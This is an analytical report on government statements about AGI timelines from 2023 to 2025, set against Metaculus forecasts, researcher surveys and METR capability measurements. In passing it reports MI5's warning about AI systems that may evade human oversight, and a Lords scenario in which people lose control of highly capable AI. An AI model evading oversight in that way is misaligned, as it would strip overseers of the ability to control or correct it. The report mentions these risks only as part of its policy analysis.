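# Official AGI expectations from 2023 to 2025 compared with forecasting platforms, expert surveys and measured capability

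## The statements, the forecasts and the terms used to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Between 2023 and 2025, some government leaders and agencies began to describe it as only years away, others dismissed it, and the United States Congress included it in a law without naming a year. Meanwhile, thousands of forecasters and AI researchers gave their own dates, and research groups measured what AI systems could do. Comparing the official and unofficial dates can show whether governments expected AGI earlier or later than informed observers did, or simply repeated someone else's date.

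Official statements, forecasts and surveys are easy to compare badly because the years they give may refer to different events. An official may speak loosely of human-level AI, while a forecasting site's question covers a system that can pass a robotic assembly task and a survey's question covers every task that people do for pay.

### What the dates refer to

There is no agreed definition of AGI. In *Pathways to AGI* (2026), opinion ranges from commentators who deny that AGI will ever come to Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, who has speculated that some commercial models already reach a kind of it. Many definitions come from AI companies and tend to follow the features of the models those companies offer. More evidence about the models does not always settle the question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed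 a research team's claim in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The parties largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

Two definitions of AGI published within a year of each other require different levels of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and tests for it with the batteries of questions that psychologists use on people. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, set a higher bar in its annual report of November 2024. Its AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to a quotation from the report in MeriTalk, an outlet covering government technology. The paper compares AI with one educated person, who may lack the skills for most professions, while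 the commission compares it with the best person in every field. If a single skill proved hard to master, an AI could meet the paper's definition and still fall short of the commission's decades later.

Neither definition comes with a date, but a survey by the research group AI Impacts shows how much wording can change a forecast date. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 1,714 researchers about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. The researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, even though an occupation seems to be no more than a set of tasks. Grace and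 colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know its cause. The question about occupations followed others about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made respondents more cautious. It would be rash to conclude that researchers expect the two events to come seven decades apart.

A date also depends on which stage of AGI's arrival the speaker has in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, its deployment in widely used products, and its measurable effect on productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts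 no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The review itself mixes the stages up when it describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, because the survey respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

### Medians, quartiles and implied dates

Forecasters on these questions usually spread probability over many years, and the median and quartiles summarise that spread. The *median forecast* is the date by which a forecaster or group gives the event a 50% chance. The *quartiles* are the dates by which the chance reaches 25% and 75%.

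Suppose that in March 2025 a forecaster, Ana, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 (her lower quartile), a 50% chance by 2034 (her median) and a 75% chance by 2045 (her upper quartile). In the same month a minister tells parliament that AGI will arrive "within five years". The statement's *implied date*, meaning the year or span of years it gives or implies for AGI's arrival, is the span up to March 2030. That span ends about four years before Ana's median, so the minister expects AGI earlier than she does. It also ends after her lower quartile, so she gives the minister's claim a better than one in four chance of coming true. If the minister had said that AGI *could* arrive within five years, the two would not disagree.

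Individual forecasts can be combined into a group forecast in different ways. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, takes the median of its users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves. In both cases, a wide gap between the quartiles reflects uncertainty about the future, not the margin of error that opinion pollsters report, so asking ten times as many people would not by itself narrow it.

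### What kind of statement, and whose

A *prediction* is a claim that AGI will or probably will arrive by a given time. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made one in May 2025 when she said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026.

A *planning assumption* is a possibility that a government prepares for without asserting that it is the most likely outcome. Section 1535 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, is a clear example. Its text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials. The committee must write policy for AI systems more advanced than any now in existence, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also analyse where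 the technology is heading over several time horizons and what adversaries might do with it. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, summarises the job as forecasting AI development and planning for systems such as AGI. The section does not define AGI or predict when it will arrive. Its only dates are administrative: the committee must exist by 1 April 2026 and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the arrangement lapses at the end of 2027.

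Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts the way defence planners approach a crisis over Taiwan, preparing for one even if they think it unlikely because the consequences would be so large. The British government similarly told the House of Lords in January 2026 that it would "remain vigilant and prepare for new AI risks", according to the record at Westminster Brief, but gave no date.

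A *report of what others expect* passes on somebody else's view. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative peer, told the Lords in February 2026 that "most experts predict this to happen between 2040 and 2045", adding "if at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His claim about what experts predict can be checked against surveys now, whether or not the experts are right about AI. Remarks often don't fit neatly into one category. Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China commission, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and argued that the United States had to get there first. He was describing a general mood to justify a programme, and he named no year.

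Who makes a statement matters as much as the verb they use. A head of government or a minister can commit a government, so what they say in office is the closest thing to an official expectation. An adviser may know what the government thinks but usually cannot commit it. Former advisers can talk more freely and speak only for themselves, though their remarks may reveal what colleagues believed at the time. The head of an agency speaks within its remit. For example, the director-general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control" as a possible threat but gave no timetable.

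Congress may ignore an advisory commission's recommendations. A legislative committee's report represents the views of the members who back it, and a single legislator such as Lord Ranger speaks for himself. Section 1535 has more authority as an act of government than any of these because both chambers passed it, but it is weaker evidence of when anyone expected AGI than a minister's plain statement would be. On the pages where it collects public figures' predictions, Metaculus counts only those the figures made themselves, not those given by a spokesperson.

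### The yardsticks

A forecasting platform lets anyone who signs up assign probabilities to precisely worded questions, combines these into a Community Prediction and scores each forecaster once the outcome is clear. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that this is not a prediction market, where people trade on the outcome. Two Metaculus questions concern AGI, the *general AI question* and the *weakly general AI question*. The second is less demanding and has no robotics test.

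A researcher survey asks people who work on AI for their estimated dates or probabilities, as AI Impacts did in autumn 2023 with 2,778 authors from six leading publication venues. The respondents know the technology firsthand but, as Grace and colleagues concede, may lack skill in forecasting.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys superforecasters, experts and the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments on shorter-run questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that this skill may not transfer to distant events without precedent.

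A capability measurement records only what AI systems can do at a given time. The main one in this report is the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

### Three views and their predictions

If officials expected AGI sooner than forecasters did, the dates implied by their statements should be earlier than the median forecasts made in the same month for a comparable event. A gap of one year would be weak evidence, since a small difference in definition could account for it. The evidence would be strong if an official's date fell before the lower quartile, because forecasters would have given the event less than a 25% chance of happening by then.

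If officials lagged behind forecasters, they should have adopted a given date for AGI long after forecasters did. The test counts the months between when the forecasters' median first reached an official's implied date and when the official spoke. A minister who calls AGI science fiction while the median forecast is ten years away also counts as lagging, even without naming a year.

If officials borrowed their numbers, their wording and dates should be traceable to a source, such as a company chief's essay, a published survey or a briefing. A shared year is weak evidence of borrowing, because many people can settle on the same round number independently. Provided that the source came first, a shared phrase is stronger evidence, and an official's own attribution is stronger still. Borrowing is also compatible with both of the other views, since an official may run ahead of the forecasters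 by repeating a bullish company chief's date, or lag behind them by repeating an old survey. Either way, the borrowed statement adds no independent evidence about AI, even if the official is senior.

The first two views depend on using the forecast that stood on the day of the statement, because forecasts change and sometimes move later. In February 2025 the community median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, with quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. By the end of October the median had moved to June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. An official who said in February that AGI would come in 2031 would look slightly cautious against the February median but about two years too early against the October one.

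Forecasting platforms make the right comparison easy because later changes don't alter the earlier record. Metaculus illustrates this with three imaginary forecasters, Alex, Bailey and Cedar, who put the probability of an event at 80%, 60% and 20%. The Community Prediction on the second day is 60%. When Bailey withdraws after the third day, it falls to 50%, but the entry for the second day remains 60%.

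Surveys need more care because respondents answer before the results are published. The AI Impacts respondents answered in the autumn of 2023, and Grace and colleagues published the results in January 2024. A statement an official made in December 2023 can be compared with the researchers' opinions, but the official could not have drawn on the paper. METR's measurements need the same care. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and calculated it for models going back to 2019, so its figures can show what AI agents could do when an official spoke in 2023, but the official could not have seen them.

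## The view that officials ran ahead of the forecasters

People who think that officials ran ahead of the forecasters object to the influence of AI companies as well as to the officials' dates. They say that these companies, which need investors to believe that AGI is near, had by 2025 convinced many people in government who lacked the technical knowledge to judge for themselves, and that those people were making expensive policy on the assumption that AGI was imminent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this argument in March 2025 in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, replying to a suggestion that leaders were not taking the possibility seriously. Marcus thought that suggestion absurd, because President Biden's AI adviser took near-term AGI seriously, as did Elon Musk, who was then close to President Trump. He also believed that Britain and the United States had set up research centres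 largely on the premise that AGI might be near. He guessed that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, took near-term AGI seriously too, but he based this on Sacks's friendship with Musk.

The main evidence for this view is an interview that the Biden adviser Ben Buchanan gave to the New York Times and a congressional commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI.

### What Klein said and what Buchanan said

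Buchanan appeared on the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show in March 2025, about six weeks after the Biden administration ended. The newspaper titled the episode "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", but nobody in it represented a government.

The host, Ezra Klein, gave the nearest dates. In his introduction he wrote that AGI was "arriving in just a couple of years" and would come during Trump's term. He attributed both claims to other people, among them staff at AI labs, researchers who follow the labs' work and former White House officials, but he plainly found them convincing. He said that anyone who had been telling themselves this wasn't coming ought to question that. Later in the conversation he spoke of the technology "landing in a two- to three-year time frame", which implies a date between March 2027 and March 2028.

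Buchanan's own prediction was looser than Klein's. He expected extraordinarily capable AI systems within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. He told Klein that he did not love the term AGI but thought it would fit. Asked what these systems would be able to do, he gave the usual definition of AGI, "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do", and said he did not know whether anything would quite meet it in the next four years or so. He did expect something like it in that time, a system of remarkable breadth that would in some cases exceed human ability.

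Others dropped much of this when they retold it. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)* says Buchanan thinks AGI itself might be only a few years away, probably in Trump's second term. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* says he believes "transformative AI" will probably arrive before the end of the decade, which is a slightly later date for a different event, since that term usually refers to AI's effects on society. Klein's own introduction, which mentions "A.G.I. – or something like A.G.I." on the horizon, is closer to the conversation. Anyone who compares Buchanan with the forecasters has to decide which of these events he was dating. He implied that something like AGI would arrive by January 2029, but he gave no date for AGI by the definition he quoted and doubted that four years would be enough. The Metaculus community's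 median on the general AI question was then around 2030, so a forecaster in the middle of that community could have said much the same.

The episode contains little argument about timing. It lasts a little over an hour, and the part labelled "Artificial General Intelligence" takes up less than two minutes, compared with 22 minutes for the race with China. Buchanan based his view on the trends he had watched from the White House. Klein had wanted him as a guest partly because he had no connection to an AI lab. That is weak evidence against the charge that he was repeating the industry's views, since an adviser without such ties may still get most of his information from the labs.

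One exchange has caused a dispute about how sure Buchanan was. Klein complained that conversations about AI policy begin with perhaps the most transformative technology in history and become vague as soon as anyone asks what to do about it. Buchanan replied, "I think there should be an intellectual humility here." He added that you could consistently extend the trend lines and conclude that the technology was close without having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. Marcus took this as a gentle rebuke to Klein's certainty about dates and congratulated Buchanan on it. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan had meant uncertainty about what to do, and Marcus added a note conceding that Klein might well be right.

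Klein's reading fits Buchanan's words better. Right after mentioning humility, Buchanan said that you have to understand what you are doing and why before taking a policy action. He was modest about policy but fairly confident that something was coming soon, so the exchange is stronger evidence than Marcus first thought for the view that officials ran ahead of the forecasters.

Buchanan also said the Biden team had believed it was laying a foundation for something that would come only after Biden left office and that his successors would have to handle. This is useful evidence that people in the White House expected powerful AI some time after January 2025. But Buchanan was recalling this after the handover, and his account doesn't show what date anyone there had in mind in 2023 or 2024.

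### Marcus's objections

Marcus thought Buchanan's definition of AGI was reasonable but put the chance of anyone meeting it within two to three years at almost zero. He discounted what the industry says about itself, and he thought current systems lacked four abilities that any general intelligence must have: applying what it has learned to new cases, however unlike its training data they are; reasoning reliably with abstractions; keeping track of individuals and their properties without making things up; and understanding complicated sentences. He had listed the same four problems in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* and thought that nobody had found a principled solution to any of them since.

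Marcus used long multiplication as his example. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason in steps, failed at problems such as multiplying a 20-digit number by a 19-digit one, which a good calculator would get right. He did not think long multiplication mattered much in itself, but he used it because very long numbers show whether a model has learned a rule or is repeating something close to an example it has seen. This is hard to tell in most subjects because the training data of commercial models is secret.

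He then considered three possibilities: all four problems would be solved almost at once, some would be solved in the next two or three years while others took longer, or AGI was impossible. He saw no reason in principle why it should be impossible. He thought solving all four at once would be close to a miracle, since they remained unsolved after a quarter of a century and half a trillion dollars. He therefore expected slow, difficult progress over an unknown length of time.

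Marcus also complained about what Klein and Buchanan had left out. The press had reported that Orion, the OpenAI project meant to produce GPT-5, was late and disappointing, and OpenAI had eventually released it as GPT-4.5 to mixed reviews. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and the investor Marc Andreessen had both suggested that ever larger models yielded diminishing returns. Grok 3, a model from Musk's company xAI, was 15 times the size of its predecessor, and reviewers had generally found it disappointing too. Nadella had acknowledged that AI had so far done very little for GDP. The industry also had a long record of promising too much, including on driverless cars.

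Some of this reflected a short, disappointing period. Marcus was writing days after the release of GPT-4.5, and his complaint that models could not cope with unfamiliar problems has held up poorly. According to Sarma and colleagues, by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was scoring roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a test that uses novel puzzles so that memorised answers are of little help. Later models have scored higher.

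The argument from elimination is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that these problems need principled solutions. If a model's errors can shrink gradually until it is as reliable as a competent person, it could do almost any human cognitive task without such solutions. Marcus himself noted that o1 multiplied better than the older GPT-4o, and attributed part of the gain to special training in mathematics. He also said that AGI should make no arithmetic errors, even though people make them. That is stricter than the definition he had accepted from Buchanan, under which a system that multiplied about as well as a person with a pencil would pass. His period of two to three years ends by March 2028, so the question is still open.

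In his essay, Marcus compared Klein and Buchanan with his own judgement and with the many academics who share his doubts about language models, but not with forecasters. The essay therefore doesn't show that officials ran ahead of forecasters, since an official could expect AGI much sooner than Marcus does and still match the Metaculus forecast. He also aimed most of his criticism at Klein, the journalist, writing that it was "more Klein than Buchanan" who had simply assumed that AGI was imminent.

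### A "Manhattan Project-like" programme

Serving officials proposed the crash programme. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the national security implications of trade with China. Its 12 members unanimously approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) and sent it to the leaders of both chambers on 19 November 2024. The report contains 32 recommendations "for congressional consideration", and the commissioners put the AGI programme first among the ten they considered most important.

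The commissioners wrote that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. They proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with the money to pay for them. They also proposed that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority a defence order can have. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before other work.

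The definition attached to the recommendation is muddled. It first describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then requires that AGI surpass the sharpest human minds (MeriTalk's quotation had "usurp"). A system that only matched people in every domain would meet the first requirement but not the second. Since the commissioners were asking Congress to fund a race to AGI, one would have expected them to define it more clearly.

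The commissioners gave no date or probability for AGI. Their supporting evidence is in the report's chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), whose key findings do not mention AGI. The findings compare the two countries' positions in AI and mostly place the United States ahead, with leads in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. The chapter cites an estimate that Chinese manufacturers are about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. The future dates in its discussion of AI come from Chinese industrial plans, such as the 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and a target for national computing capacity by 2025. The chapter therefore shows who was ahead in 2024, but not how far away the commissioners thought AGI was. It also credits OpenAI with a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and this error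 reduces confidence in the commissioners' technical knowledge.

The commissioners may have known more than they published. They heard 59 witnesses that year, received classified as well as unclassified briefings, and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, has described how he argued for it, and his case did not depend on a secret timetable. He argued for acting early because nobody can be sure of getting a warning. "We should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, he recalled telling his colleagues, in an interview with Axios in February 2025. He added that the country should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover one day that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

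Kuiken pictured the programme as a set of contracts with AI companies, modelled on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged that there were risks along the way and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, worried mainly about complacency. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had gone further when the report came out, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was making a contestable claim about what China was doing in 2024, not forecasting when anyone would succeed.

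Unlike President Kennedy, who gave Apollo until the end of the 1960s, the commission set no deadline for its programme, so there is no implied date to compare with a median forecast. At most, one can infer that the commissioners thought AGI was close enough to make multiyear contracts worth signing.

### Preparing without predicting

Defenders of these officials answer that a government can prepare for AGI without expecting it soon. Sarma and colleagues give the fullest argument for planning this way in their 2026 review for RAND. They want policymakers to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Planners would use forecasts to help choose several futures that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, then work out what they would do in each, instead of basing policy on a single predicted year.

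The authors avoid a single date for two reasons. The first is that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not happened. They rate forecasts of a specific year among the weakest signals available and put much more trust in the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. The second is that they think preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government has done nothing, the result could be dangerous capabilities without safeguards, confused regulation and the loss of ground to better-organised countries. If the government starts preparing in the 2020s and the technology arrives in 2050, it will have paid early for technical staff, testing facilities and monitoring, most of which it would have found useful anyway.

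Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives by some date, *C* the cost of preparing and *L* the loss that preparation would prevent if AGI arrives. Preparing is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If a testing institute costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm, the threshold is 2%. A minister who gives AGI a 5% chance by 2032 should build the institute, and so should one who gives it 60%. An observer who sees only the institute cannot tell which forecast the minister holds, so it is a mistake to read a forecast into every official act of preparation.

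Anyone can use the same arithmetic to justify almost any spending by making *L* large enough, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that *C* is easy to underestimate. Clumsy early regulation can favour large companies over small ones, obstruct open-source developers and discourage research, and no one can count the inventions that were never pursued. These losses are harder to notice than a disaster the government failed to prepare for, because they are spread over many people and years and have no obvious culprit.

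They propose separating measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as building expertise, testing capacity and international forums, from measures that make sense only if it arrives soon, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements. They would also have different kinds of policy respond to different evidence. Security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for research should stay steady whatever the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, provided that the government has already set up the means to deliver it. Officials should also decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

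Some of the policies that Marcus attacked look better by this standard. He wrote that export controls on chips rested almost entirely on the assumption that AGI was near and that language models would achieve it. In the interview, Buchanan had defended the controls as "a robustly good thing that we could do early", to buy time. The commission's chapter also credits them with helping to preserve the American lead in computing power, which is useful to a government even if AGI is 40 years away. Marcus has a stronger case when he asks for more research into alternatives to language models. Sarma and colleagues would probably agree, since they favour investments that would keep their value if the current approach to AI were replaced.

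It is much harder to defend the commission's programme as insurance. Giving AI orders priority for defence supplies takes capacity from other uses, which would not be worth it if AGI were decades away. A high *C* also needs a high *p* to justify it, so an expensive crash programme is better evidence of its supporters' expectations than a small testing institute is. A programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI is also meant to bring AGI about sooner, whereas officers who plan for a war over Taiwan are not trying to start one. According to the same review, forecasts can attract money and talent and so hasten what they predict. The commissioners' proposal would have had the same effect on a national scale, though it included no forecast.

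### Which statements were predictions

Given this arithmetic, one way to test an official's statement is to ask whether it would still make sense coming from someone who thought AGI had only a 5% chance of arriving in the period. The test does not depend on whether the official used the word "prepare".

Kuiken's remark passes easily. A person can assume that surprises are possible while thinking any particular surprise unlikely, and planners routinely say "we should assume". Section 1535 of the December 2025 defence authorisation act passes too, because a study committee costs little enough to be a sensible precaution at almost any probability. It was also much less than the crash programme the commission had asked for 13 months earlier. The commission's recommendation is a borderline case. It sets a goal rather than making a prediction, but few people would fund a Manhattan Project on a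 5% chance unless they thought, as some of the commissioners may have, that coming second would be ruinous.

Buchanan's statement fails the test because saying that extraordinarily capable systems will quite likely arrive during the current presidency implies odds well above 5%. The planning defence covers what he said the Biden administration did, such as imposing chip controls and founding an AI safety institute, but not what he told Klein to expect. Ursula von der Leyen was in office when she said in May 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, and her statement fails for the same reason.

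Given the planning defence, the commission's report can still count as evidence of alarm, but not of an early date. The claim that officials ran ahead of the forecasters therefore rests on dated predictions like these two. Both speakers hedged more about the event than about the year. Buchanan spoke of something like AGI, and von der Leyen of AI approaching human reasoning, which a system could do for a long time without reaching it. Neither defined the event precisely enough for a forecaster to score the prediction.

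## The view that officials lagged behind the forecasters

By 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus's general AI question had moved from around the middle of the century to about a decade away. Over the next two years, most official British and American texts on AI either left AGI out or mentioned something like it only to stress how uncertain it was. Two White House advisers who addressed the question directly in August 2025 were dismissive. People who think officials lagged conclude that governments were slow to absorb a public forecast, and that they made long-term plans for AI without considering the event most likely to disrupt those plans.

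### How to measure a lag

A *lag* is the time between a forecasting platform's median first reaching a date for AGI and that date appearing in an official text. If a British minister had told Parliament at the end of October 2025 that AGI would arrive in 2033, the lag would have been roughly two years, because the Metaculus median first fell to about 2033 in 2023. A minister who named 2027, which the median had never reached, would have been ahead of the forecasters.

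The example also shows a weakness in the measure. The median moved later during 2025 and was back at 2033 by the end of October, so the minister would have agreed with the forecasters on the day of the speech. The lag would be the same whether the minister had ignored Metaculus for two years or checked it that morning. A lag should count against an official only if the forecast on the day of the speech was also earlier than the official's date.

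A bigger problem is that the measure needs an official date for AGI, and none of the texts that best support this view adopts one, so nobody can calculate a lag in months from them. One can only ask how close each text came to a forecast, and whether someone who believed the Metaculus median could have written the same words.

### Sunak and the House of Lords

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, spoke about AI at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first global summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he never used the term AGI and gave no year. He said there was a risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind "sometimes referred to as 'super intelligence'". He described this as among the most unlikely and extreme cases, noted that some experts thought it would never happen, and told the public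 not to lose sleep over it "right now".

Sunak was reassuring people about losing control of AI, which is a different matter from when AGI will arrive, though his remark sounds dismissive. Someone can expect AGI in 2033 and also expect people to stay in charge of it. He also didn't use the uncertainty as a reason to wait. He said leaders had a responsibility to act because the developers themselves were warning of these dangers. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute and proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. The UK Government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists three papers issued with the speech, including one from the Government Office for Science with scenarios running to 2030.

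A prime minister could have made this speech whether he thought AGI had a 5% or a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. The speech is therefore poor evidence that Sunak lagged behind the forecasters or that he agreed with them.

Three months later, in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote that his government had recently moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee called wider concerns about existential risk exaggerated, and concluded that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and "highly likely not within the next decade". This appears to contradict the forecasters, whose median was about 2033.

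However, the committee was estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Its main scenario begins with governments and companies building extremely intelligent AI into important systems for political, economic or military advantage, and ends with people losing control. For that to happen by 2034, such an AI must first arrive and people must then lose control of it, all before the deadline. If a catastrophe of this kind requires AGI, its probability is

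*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(AGI) × *P*(catastrophe given AGI),

with every term referring to events before 2034. A peer who accepted the forecasters' 50% for AGI, and gave a 10% chance of catastrophe if it came, would get 5%. That peer could have signed the report.

The committee's wording is also less precise than it sounds. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for probabilities of about 80 to 90%. If the peers meant the same, they were allowing a 10 to 20% chance of a global catastrophe within ten years, and few people would call concern about that exaggerated. In the same passage they describe the chance as "remote", which means 5% or less on the analysts' scale.

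The evidence the peers cite offers little support for so much confidence about a whole decade. They had set out to study language models over the next three years. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, told them he did not see a strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought these models were a piece of the puzzle but not on the direct path to superintelligence, partly because they could not make and carry out long-term plans. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this, so his evidence is weak support for a confident claim about the next ten. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs for catastrophic risks from AI. The peers called this a blind spot and asked the new safety institute to work on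 it immediately, which makes their confidence harder to understand.

One sentence in the report is better evidence of a lag. Citing a government discussion paper from the previous October, the peers noted that some surveys of people in the industry put the chance of human-level intelligence by 2035 at 10%, while other respondents thought it unlikely and were not concerned. On Metaculus, the chance of a comparable event by 2035 was then above 50%. The peers' discussion included only the lower figure. The two numbers come from different groups answering different questions, and the peers reported the 10% without endorsing it. Still, they should have mentioned the fivefold disagreement, and the higher figure would have made their ten-year judgement look less secure.

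### Two action plans without AGI

The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, a year after the Lords report, does not mention AGI. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan at the request of Peter Kyle, the technology secretary. It makes 50 recommendations for using AI to make the country richer.

Clifford did make one dated forecast, that AI would be "a dominant factor" in the economy and in national security by 2029 if progress continued at the pace of the previous five years. He based this on the growth in computing power. Developers had trained the leading models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much as those of 2019, a more than sixfold increase every year, and he thought a similar rise was likely by 2029.

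This forecast concerns the effects of AI, which usually come after the capability that produces them. Someone who expects AI to dominate the economy by 2029 is hardly behind a forecaster whose median for AGI is 2030. But Clifford's forecast was conditional, and AI well short of AGI might fulfil it. He also wrote that nobody could be certain what AI would look like in ten years. He judged that experts, on balance, expected rapid progress, and that the country would lose more by preparing too little than by preparing too much. He called investing in AI an "asymmetric bet", and Sarma and colleagues later made much the same argument about preparing for AGI.

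In his foreword to the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), Prime Minister Keir Starmer endorsed the plan and presented AI as already here and useful, saying it could help doctors read scans and councils find potholes. He too left out AGI. His government did promise to consult on a law covering critical risks from the next generation of the most powerful models, so it expected them to be considerably more capable.

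The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, has sections on AI research, on understanding how models work and on testing them, but none of these mentions AGI. The plan says that slow adoption, especially in large organisations, was holding AI back more than any shortage of models or applications. It also says that future breakthroughs might transform AI as much as language models had. It told the intelligence agencies to gather information on foreign frontier projects and asked a new research hub at the Department of Labor to plan for a range of possible effects on work. These precautions are sensible whether or not AGI is near.

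The usual objection to reading disbelief into these plans is that a government may expect AGI without mentioning it. It may avoid the term because nobody agrees on what it means, or because a minister who names a year will have to answer for it. A plan for data centres and training courses may also not need the term.

Leaving AGI out of such a plan can still be some evidence that a government doesn't expect it, depending on how often a government that did expect it would leave it out. Suppose a government expecting AGI within ten years would omit it 40% of the time, and a government not expecting it would omit it 90% of the time. An observer who began with even odds should then lower the probability that the government expects AGI within ten years to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. But if ministers dislike the term so much that even a government expecting AGI would omit it 85% of the time,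 the probability falls only to 49%. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for Britain, since Clifford was willing to predict enormous effects by 2029 without ever mentioning AGI.

### The White House advisers

White House advisers commented publicly on AGI in August 2025. David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, published a long post on X on 9 August, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). In the full text, reproduced in *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), he rejected the idea of a "rapid take-off" in which one company's model improves itself and leaves all others behind. He wrote that the leading models were performing about equally well, overtaking one another and becoming more specialised. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself", but added that the situation could change. Sriram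 Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further that month, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and had now effectively been proved wrong.

Neither man gave a date. Sacks's evidence mainly concerns whether one company would run away with the lead, and five companies could reach AGI within months of one another in 2030 without that happening. His remark about overhyped AGI shows his attitude toward it but doesn't indicate when he expected it.

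Whether Krishnan disagreed with the forecasters depends on what he meant by "imminent". At the end of October 2025, the Metaculus community's lower quartile on the general AI question was October 2028, which implies a one-in-four chance of AGI within three years. If he meant within three years, the community also thought AGI unlikely, though it had not ruled it out as "disproved" would suggest. If he meant within ten years, the community clearly disagreed with him, because its median was less than eight years away.

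The timing of the remarks also weakens the claim that officials lagged behind the forecasters. Between February and October 2025, the Metaculus median shifted to a date more than three years later, while the advisers became more sceptical in public. Criticising the advisers for not catching up with the February forecast would therefore mean faulting them for not adopting a date that the forecasters were abandoning.

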